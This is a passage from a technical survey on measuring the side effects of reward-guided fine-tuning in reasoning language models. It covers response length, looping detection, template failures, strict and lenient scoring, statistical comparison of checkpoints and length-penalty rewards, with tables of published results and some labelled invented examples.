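On simple tasks, much of the extra text is repeated checking. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) introduced LLMThinkBench, a benchmark of 14 basic tasks such as adding, sorting and finding a median. They read about 5,000 responses from 24 models and labeled each long trace by its main pattern. The table shows the percentage of long traces with each label for two families of reasoning models and two of ordinary chat models.

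| Main pattern | Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3 | Phi-4 (chat) | Qwen2.5 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant checking | 41 | 38 | 6 | 8 |
| Contradicting itself | 18 | 22 | 3 | 4 |
| Irrelevant exploration | 22 | 18 | 2 | 3 |
| Failing to stop | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful breakdown into steps | 16 | 20 | 89 | 85 |

These are shares of traces, not of tokens, so a trace labeled as redundant checking may still contain useful steps.

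Phi-4 used 47 tokens to divide 846 by 18. Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456 tokens to get the same answer by long division and then confirm it by multiplication, factoring and a rough estimate. In another example, it used 2,891 tokens to calculate a mean and got it wrong. But Srivastava and colleagues judged its extra steps helpful on a sorting problem, where Phi-4-reasoning used only 312 tokens, compared with 89 for Phi-4.

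Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens and 78.9 percent accuracy over all 14 tasks. Phi-4-reasoning, which learned from long traces by imitation, averaged 6,066 tokens and 72.2 percent. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which adds a little reinforcement learning, averaged 6,781 tokens and 69.5 percent. Imitation therefore multiplied the length by sixteen, and reinforcement learning added about 12 percent to that.

Long responses are hard to prevent with a prompt. When Srivastava and colleagues asked Phi-4-reasoning to answer in as few tokens as possible, it still used 2,235, and its accuracy dropped to 68.3 percent.

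Longer reasoning can still improve accuracy on simple tasks. Phi-4-mini-reasoning used almost eleven times as many tokens as Phi-4-mini, and its accuracy was 70 percent, compared with 55 percent for Phi-4-mini. The smaller chat model made more mistakes to begin with, so it had more to gain from extra reasoning.

### What an average over tasks conceals

An average over tasks can stay the same while a model's behavior changes a great deal. In this invented example, fine-tuning shortens responses to contest problems and lengthens chat replies:

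| Task | Mean tokens before | Mean tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 9,000 | 7,800 |
| Everyday chat | 400 | 1,600 |
| Mean of the two tasks | 4,700 | 4,700 |

Chat replies are now four times as long, but the mean response length hasn't changed, because shortening the mathematics responses by only 13 percent is enough to cancel the increase. If 95 percent of actual requests are chat, the average response grows from 830 to 1,910 tokens, so the operator has to generate more than twice as much text.

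Tasks with long responses dominate real averages in the same way. In the results from Bounhar and colleagues, AIME 2025 and Omni-MATH-Hard account for about 86 percent of the fall in mean length across the six benchmarks. Doubling the length of responses to school arithmetic would have raised the mean by only about 300 tokens.

Averages can also hide differences in repetition between tasks. The distilled 7B model that Duan and colleagues tested looped far more often on LoopBench than on AIME problems.

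## How should these side effects be measured?

To measure these side effects, a researcher can run the same prompts many times, under identical conditions, through the versions of the model from just before and just after reward-guided fine-tuning. For every response, the researcher records the length, the reason it stopped, any repetition, the state of each template part, and two grades, one strict and one lenient. The main difficulty is making a fair comparison, because training changes which problems the model gets wrong and which responses a program can parse.

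### Running the two checkpoints

The "before" checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) should be the last one from before reward training began. If supervised fine-tuning came first, comparing with the original base model would mix the effects of both stages.

The choice of "after" checkpoint also needs care. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained seven Qwen3 models to reason more briefly and report results from checkpoints between steps 100 and 1,440. The best test score among several checkpoints is partly due to luck, so it is safer to fix the step in advance or choose it using a separate set of prompts.

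The prompts should be new to the model and cover several tasks, and results should be reported separately for each task. Both checkpoints should use the same template, sampling settings, token limit, software and hardware. Temperature affects looping, so if it differed between checkpoints, a researcher could not tell whether training or temperature had changed the loop rate. Hochlehnert and colleagues instead recommend tuning the temperature for each model, which is fair when the aim is to rank models at their best. A second run with each checkpoint's best settings and prompt can show how much these choices matter.

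### How much scores move on their own

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy changes when only the test conditions change. The top-p setting in the table limits the choice of each token to the most probable ones.

| What changed | Largest difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Temperature | 15 points |
| Top-p | 8 points |
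| Hardware | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points for one of two models, none for the other |

Much of this is because the contests are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running benchmarks of this size at least ten times and reporting the mean and standard deviation.

Their own results show what ten runs can establish. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 28.7 percent on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Open-RS2, a version with further reinforcement learning, averaged 31.3 percent with a standard deviation of 7.7. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is

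√(4.8²/10 + 7.7²/10) ≈ 2.9 points

The lead of 2.6 points is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. DeepScaleR, another version of the same model, averaged 37.0 percent, and its lead of 8.3 points is about three times its standard error. With one run of each model, the standard error for Open-RS2 would have been 9 points.

This calculation treats the 30 problems as fixed. To check whether a result would hold on similar problems, a researcher can use a bootstrap over problems. The researcher draws a new set of problems at random from the old one, allowing repeats and keeping all responses to each problem together, then recalculates the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the recalculated differences gives a 95 percent confidence interval. Drawing individual responses instead would make the interval too narrow, because sixteen responses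 to one problem carry less information than one response to each of sixteen problems.

A change in response length can be easier to establish than a change in accuracy. Wu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. Their training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 65.8 to 67.1 percent, a gain of three correct responses out of 240. It also cut the average response from 17,900 to 12,800 tokens.

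None of these seeds account for randomness in training. To show that a side effect is caused by the training method rather than by chance in a single run, a researcher has to repeat the training, as the study of boxed-answer rewards did.

### Two length gaps and a matched comparison

The length gap for a checkpoint is

G = (mean length of wrong responses) − (mean length of right responses)

G pools all problems, so it can grow just because the model starts solving the easy ones. The within-problem length gap avoids most of this. For each problem j that has at least one right and one wrong response,

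gⱼ = (mean length of wrong responses to j) − (mean length of right responses to j)

If M is the set of these problems and |M| is how many there are, the within-problem length gap is

W = (1/|M|) · Σ gⱼ, summed over the problems in M

Comparing W over time can still be misleading, because M changes when accuracy changes. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of two kinds of problem. Wrong responses are 200 tokens longer than right ones on the first kind and 2,000 tokens longer on the second, so W is 1,100. If training then makes the model solve the first kind every time, those problems drop out of M because they no longer have wrong responses. W rises to 2,000, even though responses to the second kind haven't changed.

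The remedy is to use only B, the set of problems that have both outcomes at both checkpoints:

D = (1/|B|) · Σ (gⱼ after − gⱼ before), summed over the problems in B

In the example, D is zero.

The two sets of problems can differ a great deal. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on and off. This raises the same problem as a comparison before and after training, although the weights stayed the same. The study measured how often two wrong answers to one problem are identical, so only problems with at least two wrong answers qualified. On MATH-500, 117 problems qualified for Qwen3-8B without reasoning and only 25 with it, and 21 were in both sets.

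Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on. Restricting the comparison to shared problems reduced this difference from 13 to 8 percentage points on MATH-500 but increased it from 3.5 to 13.5 points on AMC problems. Althoubi set a minimum of ten shared problems in advance and dropped one comparison that had only seven.

The matched set has its own costs. It leaves out every problem that either checkpoint always or never solves, so D describes problems of middling difficulty. It can also be small. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that k responses include both outcomes is

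1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem 95 percent of the time, the chance of getting at least one wrong response is 34 percent with eight responses and 81 percent with 32. A researcher who expects a large gain in accuracy therefore needs more responses per problem. Otherwise, most of the problems will have no wrong responses and will drop out of the comparison.

The lengths of right and wrong responses are also worth reporting separately, since the gap between them can widen because right responses get shorter. Wu and colleagues tracked both lengths during training. In one experiment, they excluded every response above a target length from the updates. After about 200 steps, the model began to write responses above that length, and almost all of these were wrong.

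### Medians, tails and truncation

Mean response length alone can't show whether responses have become longer in general or more of them are running to the token limit. Suppose 95 of 100 responses take 1,000 tokens and five run to a limit of 32,000. The mean is 2,550 and the median is 1,000. If training raises the number of runaway responses to ten, the mean rises to 4,100 but the median stays at 1,000. Reporting the median, the 90th and 99th percentiles and the truncation rate makes it clear that the change is in the tail.

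Truncation also makes the mean response length too low, because a response cut off at 32,000 tokens would have been longer by an unknown amount. Percentiles are less affected. If 5 percent of responses hit the limit, every percentile below the 95th is still exact.

Truncation rates should be reported separately for each task. Althoubi used a limit of 32,768 tokens for every benchmark. On MATH-500, all eight model configurations reached the limit in less than 1 percent of responses, but on AIME problems the rate reached 11.4 percent. An average over the benchmarks would make the limit seem long enough for all of them.

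Repeating a test with a lower token limit can change the conclusion. Srivastava and colleagues tested models on basic arithmetic with their usual limit and again with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the version with reinforcement learning, scored 2.7 points below Phi-4-reasoning with the usual limit and 9.2 points below it with the lower one (44.3 percent against 53.5).

Rankings of training methods can also reverse when the token limit changes. Wu and colleagues evaluated several length-reducing rewards at five limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model trained with the harshest length penalty performed best at 2,000 tokens, but its reasoning collapsed at 32,000. With a different reward, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell at first and then recovered with more training, so the results also depended on when training stopped.

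Measuring accuracy at several token limits takes almost no extra compute. If a model has no information about its token limit, the limit doesn't change the text it writes before the cutoff, so researchers can generate responses once at the highest limit and truncate them at each lower one. They can then plot the share of responses that are correct and finished within L tokens, for every L up to the highest limit.

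### Three ways to detect repetition

The simplest measure is the share of n-grams that repeat earlier ones:

Rₙ = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

A 1,000-token response that ends by repeating one 20-token sentence ten times, with no other repetition, has 991 sequences of ten tokens. Of these, 820 are distinct, so R₁₀ is 17 percent. If the same loop comes at the end of a 10,000-token response, R₁₀ is less than 2 percent. Over the last 200 tokens alone, R₁₀ is about 90 percent in both cases. A fixed window at the end of the response is therefore better for finding loops, while a count over the whole response is better for measuring mild repetition, as long as the responses being compared are of similar length.

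Exact-cycle detection looks for a period q such that each token in the final stretch matches the token q places earlier. Semantic detection splits the trace into steps and checks whether each step adds anything to the earlier ones, using either a score for similarity in meaning or a second language model as judge.

| Method | Finds | Misses | Wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram count | Reused phrases, even when they are scattered | The same argument in new words | Repeated formulas, tables and code |
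| Exact cycle | A loop that runs to the end of the response | A loop with a changing part, such as a numbered attempt | Legitimate patterns, such as a recurring decimal |
| Semantic comparison | Restated steps and repeated failed attempts | Repetition that the judge does not recognize | A second check that catches a mistake |

The first two methods take little enough compute to run on every response. Semantic comparison takes more, and its results depend on the judge, so it suits a random sample whose labels a person can check. Separating loops from needless checking requires at least one exact method and one semantic method.

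### Testing a threshold on good responses

Every detector's threshold should be tested on responses that finished normally with a right answer, as well as on known failures. In *MamaReason*, a first threshold flagged nearly all the stuck responses but also nearly all the good ones. The normal responses used for testing should come from both checkpoints and from prompts not used in the final comparison.

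A loop detector's false flags matter because loops are often rare. Srivastava and colleagues found that the model failed to stop in fewer than 2 percent of the traces they labeled. Suppose 2 percent of responses loop, and a detector catches 95 percent of loops but also flags 5 percent of normal responses. Among 1,000 responses, it flags 19 of the 20 loops and 49 of the 980 normal responses, so about seven in ten flags are wrong.

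A change in the false-flag rate can also make it look as though training changed the loop rate. If training lengthens normal responses, they contain more chance repetition, and the detector may wrongly flag more of them. Suppose the false-flag rate rises from 5 to 8 percent while the true loop rate stays at 2 percent. The share of flagged responses then rises from 6.8 to 9.7 percent.

With s for the share of loops the detector catches, f for its false-flag rate and m for the share of responses it flags, the estimated loop rate is

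(m − f) / (s − f)

With the values from before training, this gives (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 2 percent. The researcher has to estimate s and f separately for each checkpoint. When loops are rare, a small error in f changes the result a lot, so it is better to choose a strict threshold with almost no false flags than to rely on the correction.

### Counting template parts

To measure template failures, researchers should class each required part of a response as valid, empty, missing or truncated, as the study of reasoning-trace collapse did for traces. They should count failures in the answer field separately, because a response can have a valid trace and no answer, or the reverse.

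Evaluations should also record why each response stopped, because raising the token limit can help only those unclosed reasoning traces that reached the previous limit.

An answer field can also contain something the grader cannot use. In Althoubi's study, 7 percent of the GPQA-Diamond responses from Gemma-3-12B, a model without a reasoning mode, answered a multiple-choice question with a calculated value instead of a letter. A check for empty or missing parts would not catch this.

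### Strict and lenient scoring

A strict score counts a response as right only if the whole template is valid and the correct answer is in the required place. A lenient score also accepts a correct answer found elsewhere. Srivastava and colleagues' program first looks in the box, then for phrases such as "the answer is", then in code blocks, and finally applies task-specific rules. It found an answer in 98.7 percent of responses.

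A separate score measured how well the models followed instructions, and the prompts told them to box their answers. That score fell 7.3 points, from 96.2 percent for Phi-4-reasoning to 88.9 percent for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, while accuracy fell 2.7 points. Measuring only lenient accuracy would have missed most of the decline in instruction following.

Lenient scoring can also be too generous. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning's responses averaged 1,013.5 tokens, so nearly all of them must have reached or come close to the limit. The model still scored 53.5 percent, probably because the scoring program extracted many answers from unfinished text, where the model had written the right number but had not yet given it as its final answer. Researchers can use the stopping reason to report such cases separately.

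*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between reading a model's answer and judging the quality of its reasoning. The benchmark describes a small machine with fixed rules and asks a model either to simulate it or to name the inputs that were necessary for a particular output. The model must end with its answer in JSON, a structured data format. A response scores zero on every step if it has no readable answer or leaves out some steps, so the published scores are lower bounds on how well the models reason.

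Holzer and colleagues then recalculated the scores for the necessary-inputs task using only the steps the program could read. The ranking of the models and training conditions stayed the same, so differences in format had not produced it.

They also tested leniency about an answer's content rather than its format. Some questions have several equally correct sets of necessary inputs, but the strict score accepts only one. Accepting all of them left the score unchanged in 51 of 76 test conditions and added at most 2.6 points in the others. The largest increases were for models that reason at length, so the strict score could be slightly unfair when comparing a checkpoint that reasons at length with one that reasons briefly.

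The treatment of missing answers can matter much more. Holzer and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.0 on the necessary-inputs task before fine-tuning in their main results, but 81.4 in their comparison of strict and relaxed scoring. The correct answer is that no input was necessary at about four in five steps, so a grader that treats a missing answer as "no constraints" would give a score of about that size. Running the grader on empty responses before the experiment would expose this fault.

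### Splitting a gain in strict accuracy

Strict accuracy is the product of two numbers:

strict accuracy = (share of valid responses) × (accuracy among valid responses)

As an invented example, suppose fine-tuning has this effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Valid responses | 70% | 95% |
| Accuracy among valid responses | 80% | 78% |
| Strict accuracy | 56% | 74.1% |

Strict accuracy rises by 18.1 percentage points, although accuracy among valid responses falls. The gain can be split between two factors, the share of responses that are valid and the accuracy among them, by multiplying the change in each by the average of the other. The rise in the valid share adds 0.25 × 0.79, or about 19.8 points, and the fall in accuracy subtracts 0.02 × 0.825, or about 1.7 points.

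The 80 percent and the 78 percent describe different sets of responses, so the drop doesn't show that the model has become slightly worse at solving problems. If the model used to run out of tokens on hard questions, its valid responses came mostly from easy ones, and training has now added the hard ones to the average.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions with one response each, and that the 700 questions with valid responses before training still have them afterward. Another 250 questions gain a valid response. Two very different outcomes produce the same totals:

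| Questions | Right before | Right after, first case | Right after, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 valid at both checkpoints | 560 (80%) | 574 (82%) | 532 (76%) |
| 250 valid only after training | 0 | 167 (67%) | 209 (84%) |
| All valid responses | 80% | 78% | 78% |

In the first case, the model has improved on the questions it could already answer in the right format, and in the second it has got worse on them.

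Because some responses were unreadable, the change in underlying accuracy can only be given as a range. If every response had been readable, accuracy before training could have been anywhere from 56 percent, if all the unreadable responses were wrong, to 86 percent, if all were right. After training, the range is 74.1 to 79.1 percent. Underlying accuracy could therefore have fallen by as much as 11.9 points or risen by as much as 23.1.

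Lenient scoring narrows this range by recovering answers from badly formatted responses. For unfinished traces, the researcher can close the trace and make the model answer, although this measures what the model would say if interrupted. Comparing only the questions with valid responses at both checkpoints also helps but, like the matched set for length, gives no information about the questions left out.

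Gemma-3-12B's results on GPQA-Diamond give a real case of the decomposition. The program could use 92.87 percent of its answers, and 35.86 percent of all its responses were right, so accuracy among usable answers was 0.3586 / 0.9287, or 38.6 percent. (Althoubi's text gives 92.87 percent as the lowest rate of usable answers in the study, but its table lists lower ones on AIME, down to 90.97 percent for Olmo-3-Think-7B.)

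Unusable answers also distort the length gap, because they tend to come from longer responses. For Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice test, the correlation between response length and having an unusable answer was 0.475. Suppose 80 right responses and 10 wrong ones with usable answers average 500 tokens, while 10 responses with unusable answers average 2,000. Counting the unusable answers as wrong produces a length gap of 750 tokens, even though the wrong responses with usable answers are the same average length as the right ones. Reporting separate average lengths for right, wrong and unusable responses keeps this formatting problem out of the length gap.

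## When is an accuracy gain worth its side effects?

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's accuracy from 60 to 66 percent and its mean response length from 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. For 100 questions, the costs are:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Tokens | 200,000 | 300,000 | +100,000 |
| Tokens per correct answer | 3,333 | 4,545 | +1,212 |

The six additional correct answers required 100,000 tokens, or 16,667 each, five times as many as a correct answer required before. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, each one costs about 17 cents, so the gain is worth having only if one more correct answer is worth more than that. Someone checking homework might not pay that much, but an engineer looking for a bug would. Each additional correct answer also replaces a wrong one, so its value includes avoiding any harm the mistake would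 have done.

*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.4 percent accuracy over five benchmarks with 518 tokens per response after supervised fine-tuning, and 39.3 percent with 745 tokens after GRPO. The model used about 1,500 tokens per correct answer after supervised fine-tuning and 1,900 after GRPO, and each additional correct answer required about 4,600 more tokens.

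Cost per correct answer can make a broken model look efficient. The same researchers trained Llama3.1-8B with GRPO, once with an ordinary reward and once with an added reward for length:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.3% | 633 | 4,427 |
| Then GRPO | 15.9% | 697 | 4,384 |
| Then GRPO with a length reward | 9.5% | 9 | 96 |

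The last model had stopped reasoning and wrote little more than an answer. Its best result was 25.8 percent on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give about 25 percent. Yet its cost per correct answer was 46 times lower than for the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

### Four other ways to decide

**Accuracy at a fixed budget** is the share of questions a model answers correctly within a token limit. It doesn't measure how far below the limit a response falls, so correct responses of 500 and 1,900 tokens count the same under a limit of 2,000. It also doesn't show accuracy at other limits, where Wu and colleagues found that the ranking of training methods can reverse.

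A budget can also cover several responses. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) shortened a 7B model's responses and had it write several in parallel. They report 27 percent higher accuracy on AIME 2024 than the original model in the same waiting time. Parallel responses save time but not tokens, so this result matters most when the budget is in seconds.

**The curve of accuracy against length** shows which models are never the best choice, because another model is more accurate and writes less. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, retested several publicly released versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B under the same conditions and compared them with their own method, DOT. These are the results on AIME 2024:

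| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.0% | 15,498 |
| LC-R1 | 22.9% | 8,000 |
| Laser-DE | 32.6% | 8,349 |
| DeepScaleR | 40.3% | 9,430 |
| DLER | 35.8% | 3,354 |
| DOT, trained with a 4,000-token limit | 43.1% | 3,342 |
| DOT, trained with an 8,000-token limit | 52.2% | 5,151 |

Only the two DOT models remain. The curve doesn't show which is better, because the more accurate one also uses more tokens, about 19,900 for each additional correct answer. Each point on the curve is an average, so it also hides loops and differences between tasks.

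**A combined score** turns accuracy and length into one number. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the fraction of tokens saved, then adds three times the relative gain in accuracy or subtracts five times the relative loss. The example at the start of this section scores −0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = −0.2, so by this measure the accuracy gain doesn't justify the extra length. If gains had a weight of six instead of three, the score would be +0.1.

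The weights in a score that combines accuracy and token use contain a hidden judgment about how much accuracy to give up for shorter responses. In one test by Peng and colleagues, a length penalty lowered DeepScaleR's mean accuracy from 72.5 to 68.3 percent, and its accuracy on GSM8K from 86.9 to 77.2 percent. The score was still slightly positive, at +0.05, because the model used a third fewer tokens.

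**Hard limits** reject a model if, for example, more than 1 percent of its responses loop or lack a valid answer. They catch failures that don't show up in averages, but they don't measure quality, so the nine-token Llama model would easily pass a limit on loops. Limits also require enough data. Zero failures in 100 responses is consistent with a true failure rate of almost 3 percent, and it takes about 300 responses without a failure to show that the rate is probably below 1 percent.

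### Chat, pipelines and hard problems

For chat, accuracy at a fixed budget is a good main measure because people are waiting for the reply. The budget should reflect how long they will wait. A hard limit on loops is also useful, since a reply that never ends is worse than a slightly weaker one.

In an automated pipeline, the operator should apply the limit on invalid outputs first. If a job has 20 steps and each gives a valid output 98 percent of the time, only 67 percent of jobs finish without a failure. At 99.8 percent per step, 96 percent do. Loops can also slow down other requests on the same processor, as Cardoso and colleagues found with DharmaOCR. The operator can then compare the models that pass the limits by cost per correct answer, including retries.

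Pipelines may also need consistently correct answers. *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) reports that training can raise the accuracy of single responses while lowering the share of questions that a model gets right every time it is sampled. A length reward made this share fall faster.

For hard problems, the curve of accuracy against tokens used and the number of extra tokens per additional correct answer are more useful, because a single solution may be worth many thousands of tokens. The best point on the curve also depends on whether the user takes one response or combines several.

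### Accuracy can peak at a middling length

Nohara and colleagues measured the curve by training families of models with different strengths of response-length control. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base for mathematics, and reused the DeepSeek model for programming. Within each family, every run used the same problems, number of steps and 16,000-token limit. They tested each model with 64 responses per contest problem and 16 per problem on the larger benchmarks.

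In many cases, accuracy rose with response length, then leveled off or fell. The clearest example is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. Its best version with a length penalty scored 24.7 percent using about 6,600 tokens per response, compared with 19.5 percent and more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty. The model therefore used about 26,700 tokens per correct answer with the penalty and more than 61,500 without it.

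The DeepSeek model also did best at a moderate response length on all four mathematics benchmarks and on the programming benchmarks. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, whose version without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best version with one.

Nohara and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the DeepSeek model's curve. The curve kept its shape when they doubled the test limit to 64,000 tokens, so truncation did not cause the drop at long lengths. It also looked similar when every run had the same computing time, so a lack of training did not explain the low scores at short lengths.

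On AIME 2025, by contrast, accuracy rose with length across the whole range, from 27.4 to 35.6 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3 to 21.5 percent for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues suggest that this contest is harder, so even the longest responses were too short to reach peak accuracy. But Qwen3-4B-Base scored about as well on AIME 2025 at long lengths as on AIME 2024, so difficulty may not be the reason.

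The drop from 24.7 to 19.5 percent could also be due to chance, since it amounts to only about one and a half problems. The higher figure is also the best result from several penalty settings, while the lower one comes from a single setting. The peaks on other benchmarks make chance less likely to explain the whole pattern, but the exact best length is uncertain.

### One answer or a vote

Nohara and colleagues also checked whether the most common answer to each problem was correct. It was correct more often as responses got longer, even where the accuracy of single responses had leveled off or fallen. But at long lengths, more of the individual responses disagreed with the most common answer.

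An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen:

| | Shorter responses | Longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, right answer | 90% | 60% |
| Problem 2, right answer | 30% | 45% |
| Problem 2, most common wrong answer | 60% | 10% |
| Accuracy of a single response | 60% | 52.5% |
| Problems solved by a vote among many responses | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Someone who reads only one response should prefer the shorter ones, but the longer ones are better for sampling many responses and taking the most common answer, because their wrong answers are scattered and rarely outnumber the correct one.

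Voting multiplies the number of tokens used. Sixteen responses of 12,000 tokens use about as many as 29 responses of 6,600. But extra votes only help identify the most common answer, which may still be wrong. With just three or five votes, scattered answers can still change the result, so the best response length probably lies between the two extremes.

Voting also requires an automatic way to tell whether two answers match. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice questions. For programming tasks, Nohara and colleagues grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs. Most chat replies have no common form that would allow such matching.

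### Two length penalties

Nohara and colleagues used several length penalties, including RLOO-LP and ALP. RLOO-LP gives a wrong response 0 and a correct response of length L

1 − α · σ((L − m) / s)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct responses to the same question, σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and α sets the strength of the length penalty. With α = 0.5, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.75, one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.87, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.63.

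The penalty in RLOO-LP depends only on relative length, so it favors shorter responses even when all of them are already short. The longest correct response in a group ranging from 100 to 120 tokens loses about as much reward as the longest in a group ranging from 1,000 to 1,200. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, tested this kind of reward and saw accuracy fall early in training while the total reward rose. They attribute this to overly short responses, especially on simple questions.

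ALP makes the penalty depend on difficulty. Its reward is

c − β · L · max(a, 1/G)

where c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, a is the share of the group that is correct, G is the group's size and β sets the strength. With β = 0.0001 and 16 responses, a response of 4,000 tokens loses 0.35 if 14 of the group are correct and only 0.05 if two are. Unlike RLOO-LP, this formula also penalizes the length of wrong responses.

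### When a model stops reasoning

Wang, Li and colleagues describe two ways that training with a length penalty can fail. In length collapse, responses shrink while the reward keeps rising, as when a model learns to write only a boxed answer. In training collapse, the reward falls along with the length, which happened when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with ALP. Nohara and colleagues also had an ALP run fail, but it succeeded when they restarted it with the same settings.

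*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) faults length penalties applied to wrong answers. The model normally learns nothing from a group of responses that are all wrong, but a length penalty makes their rewards differ, so on questions it cannot solve, the model learns only to write less. GRPO's division by the standard deviation (which Dr. GRPO omits) cancels the size of the penalty, as it does for a small format reward. Four wrong responses of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the penalty is large or tiny.

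These advantages stay bounded as the lengths become more similar, because the differences in length and their standard deviation shrink together. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed about 3.9. Lee and colleagues' claim that the advantages grow without limit is therefore incorrect, but tiny differences in length can still produce full-sized updates.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500:

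| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Length penalty on all responses | 68.0% | 561 |
| Bonus for short correct responses, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus for short correct responses, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| ACOER | 88.4% | 2,134 |

The penalty on all responses had caused the model to largely stop reasoning by step 1,200, although it had looked like a good trade after 400 steps, when the model scored 86.8 percent with 3,279 tokens.

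The evidence that penalties on wrong answers cause collapse is weaker than Lee and colleagues suggest. They combined a bonus for short correct responses with three different strengths of penalty, and all three runs collapsed. But one of the two runs without a penalty also collapsed. If every run had an even chance of collapsing, with or without a penalty, all three penalized runs would collapse one time in eight. The formula in the paper also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, while their argument depends on long ones being penalized more.

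A shortage of correct answers may be a more general cause of collapse. Wu and colleagues gave every wrong answer a reward of zero, regardless of length. When they trained a model only on questions it had solved in at most half of its attempts, its responses collapsed. Training on easier questions was stable and led to about the same accuracy on AIME 2025 as training on the full set.

Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, rewards brevity only in correct responses. It increases the bonus slowly while accuracy holds and reduces it faster when accuracy falls. It cut response length by 62 percent with almost no loss of overall accuracy, although accuracy on the hardest of MATH-500's five levels fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent. The reported computing time allows for only one run of each reward, so it is unclear how reliably ACOER prevents collapse.

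Leaving wrong answers out of the length penalty often means the longest responses go unpenalized. *ERR+* (2026) describes a newer reward that still penalizes wrong answers longer than the group's average but caps the penalty so that one extremely long response cannot dominate.

Penalties can also change what a trace discloses, as Google found when one fell by accident on a model's written reasoning.

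### When a correct answer counts against the model

A length penalty can make training discourage a correct response. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six responses, three of them correct. The penalty lowers the rewards of the correct ones from 1 each to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, while the wrong ones earn 0. The group's mean is about 0.26, so the longest correct response, at 0.20, is below average. Its advantage changes from +1 to −0.17, and training makes it less likely.

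Peng and colleagues blame the wrong answers in the group. Suppose a correct response earns 1 − γL, where γ sets the penalty per token, and a wrong one earns 0. With p for the share of correct responses and M for their mean length, a correct response's reward minus the group's mean is

(1 − p) − γ(L − pM)

The formula appears to compare the response's length with pM instead of M. If a quarter of the group is correct and correct responses average 4,000 tokens, pM is 1,000, so a correct response of average length looks 3,000 tokens too long. Peng and colleagues conclude that wrong answers lower the baseline and cause GRPO to penalize correct responses too much.

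But the same expression can also take this form:

(1 − p)(1 − γM) − γ(L − M)

Here the comparison is correctly made with M. The first part is a bonus that every correct response gets, and it grows with the share of wrong answers. The length penalty shrinks this bonus, but wrong answers still make a negative advantage less likely for a correct response. In the example from Li and colleagues, removing the three wrong answers would raise the mean to 0.51 and leave the longest correct response even further below it. That response falls below the mean because the penalty is too large compared with the reward for being correct.

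Both papers propose comparing the length of each correct response only with the lengths of other correct responses. When Peng and colleagues included wrong answers in the comparison, responses on MATH-500 grew from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens and accuracy hardly changed. An excessive length penalty would have made the responses shorter.

Reducing the penalty on hard questions seems to matter more for accuracy. Without this reduction, the model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5 to 21.9 percent.

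### When every response is too long

Another way to shorten responses is to set a low token limit during training and give zero reward to any response that exceeds it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A limit of 8,192 tokens cut average length over four benchmarks by 71 percent and accuracy by 1.6 points. On AIME, accuracy fell by 4.1 points with that limit and by 9.7 points with a limit of 4,096. More than 75 percent of the original model's AIME responses exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15 percent on MATH-500.

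A linear length penalty can produce the opposite pattern. When Peng and colleagues applied one to the same model, GSM8K accuracy fell from 81.2 to 76.1 percent while AIME 2025 accuracy rose slightly, so testing only on hard problems would not have revealed the drop.

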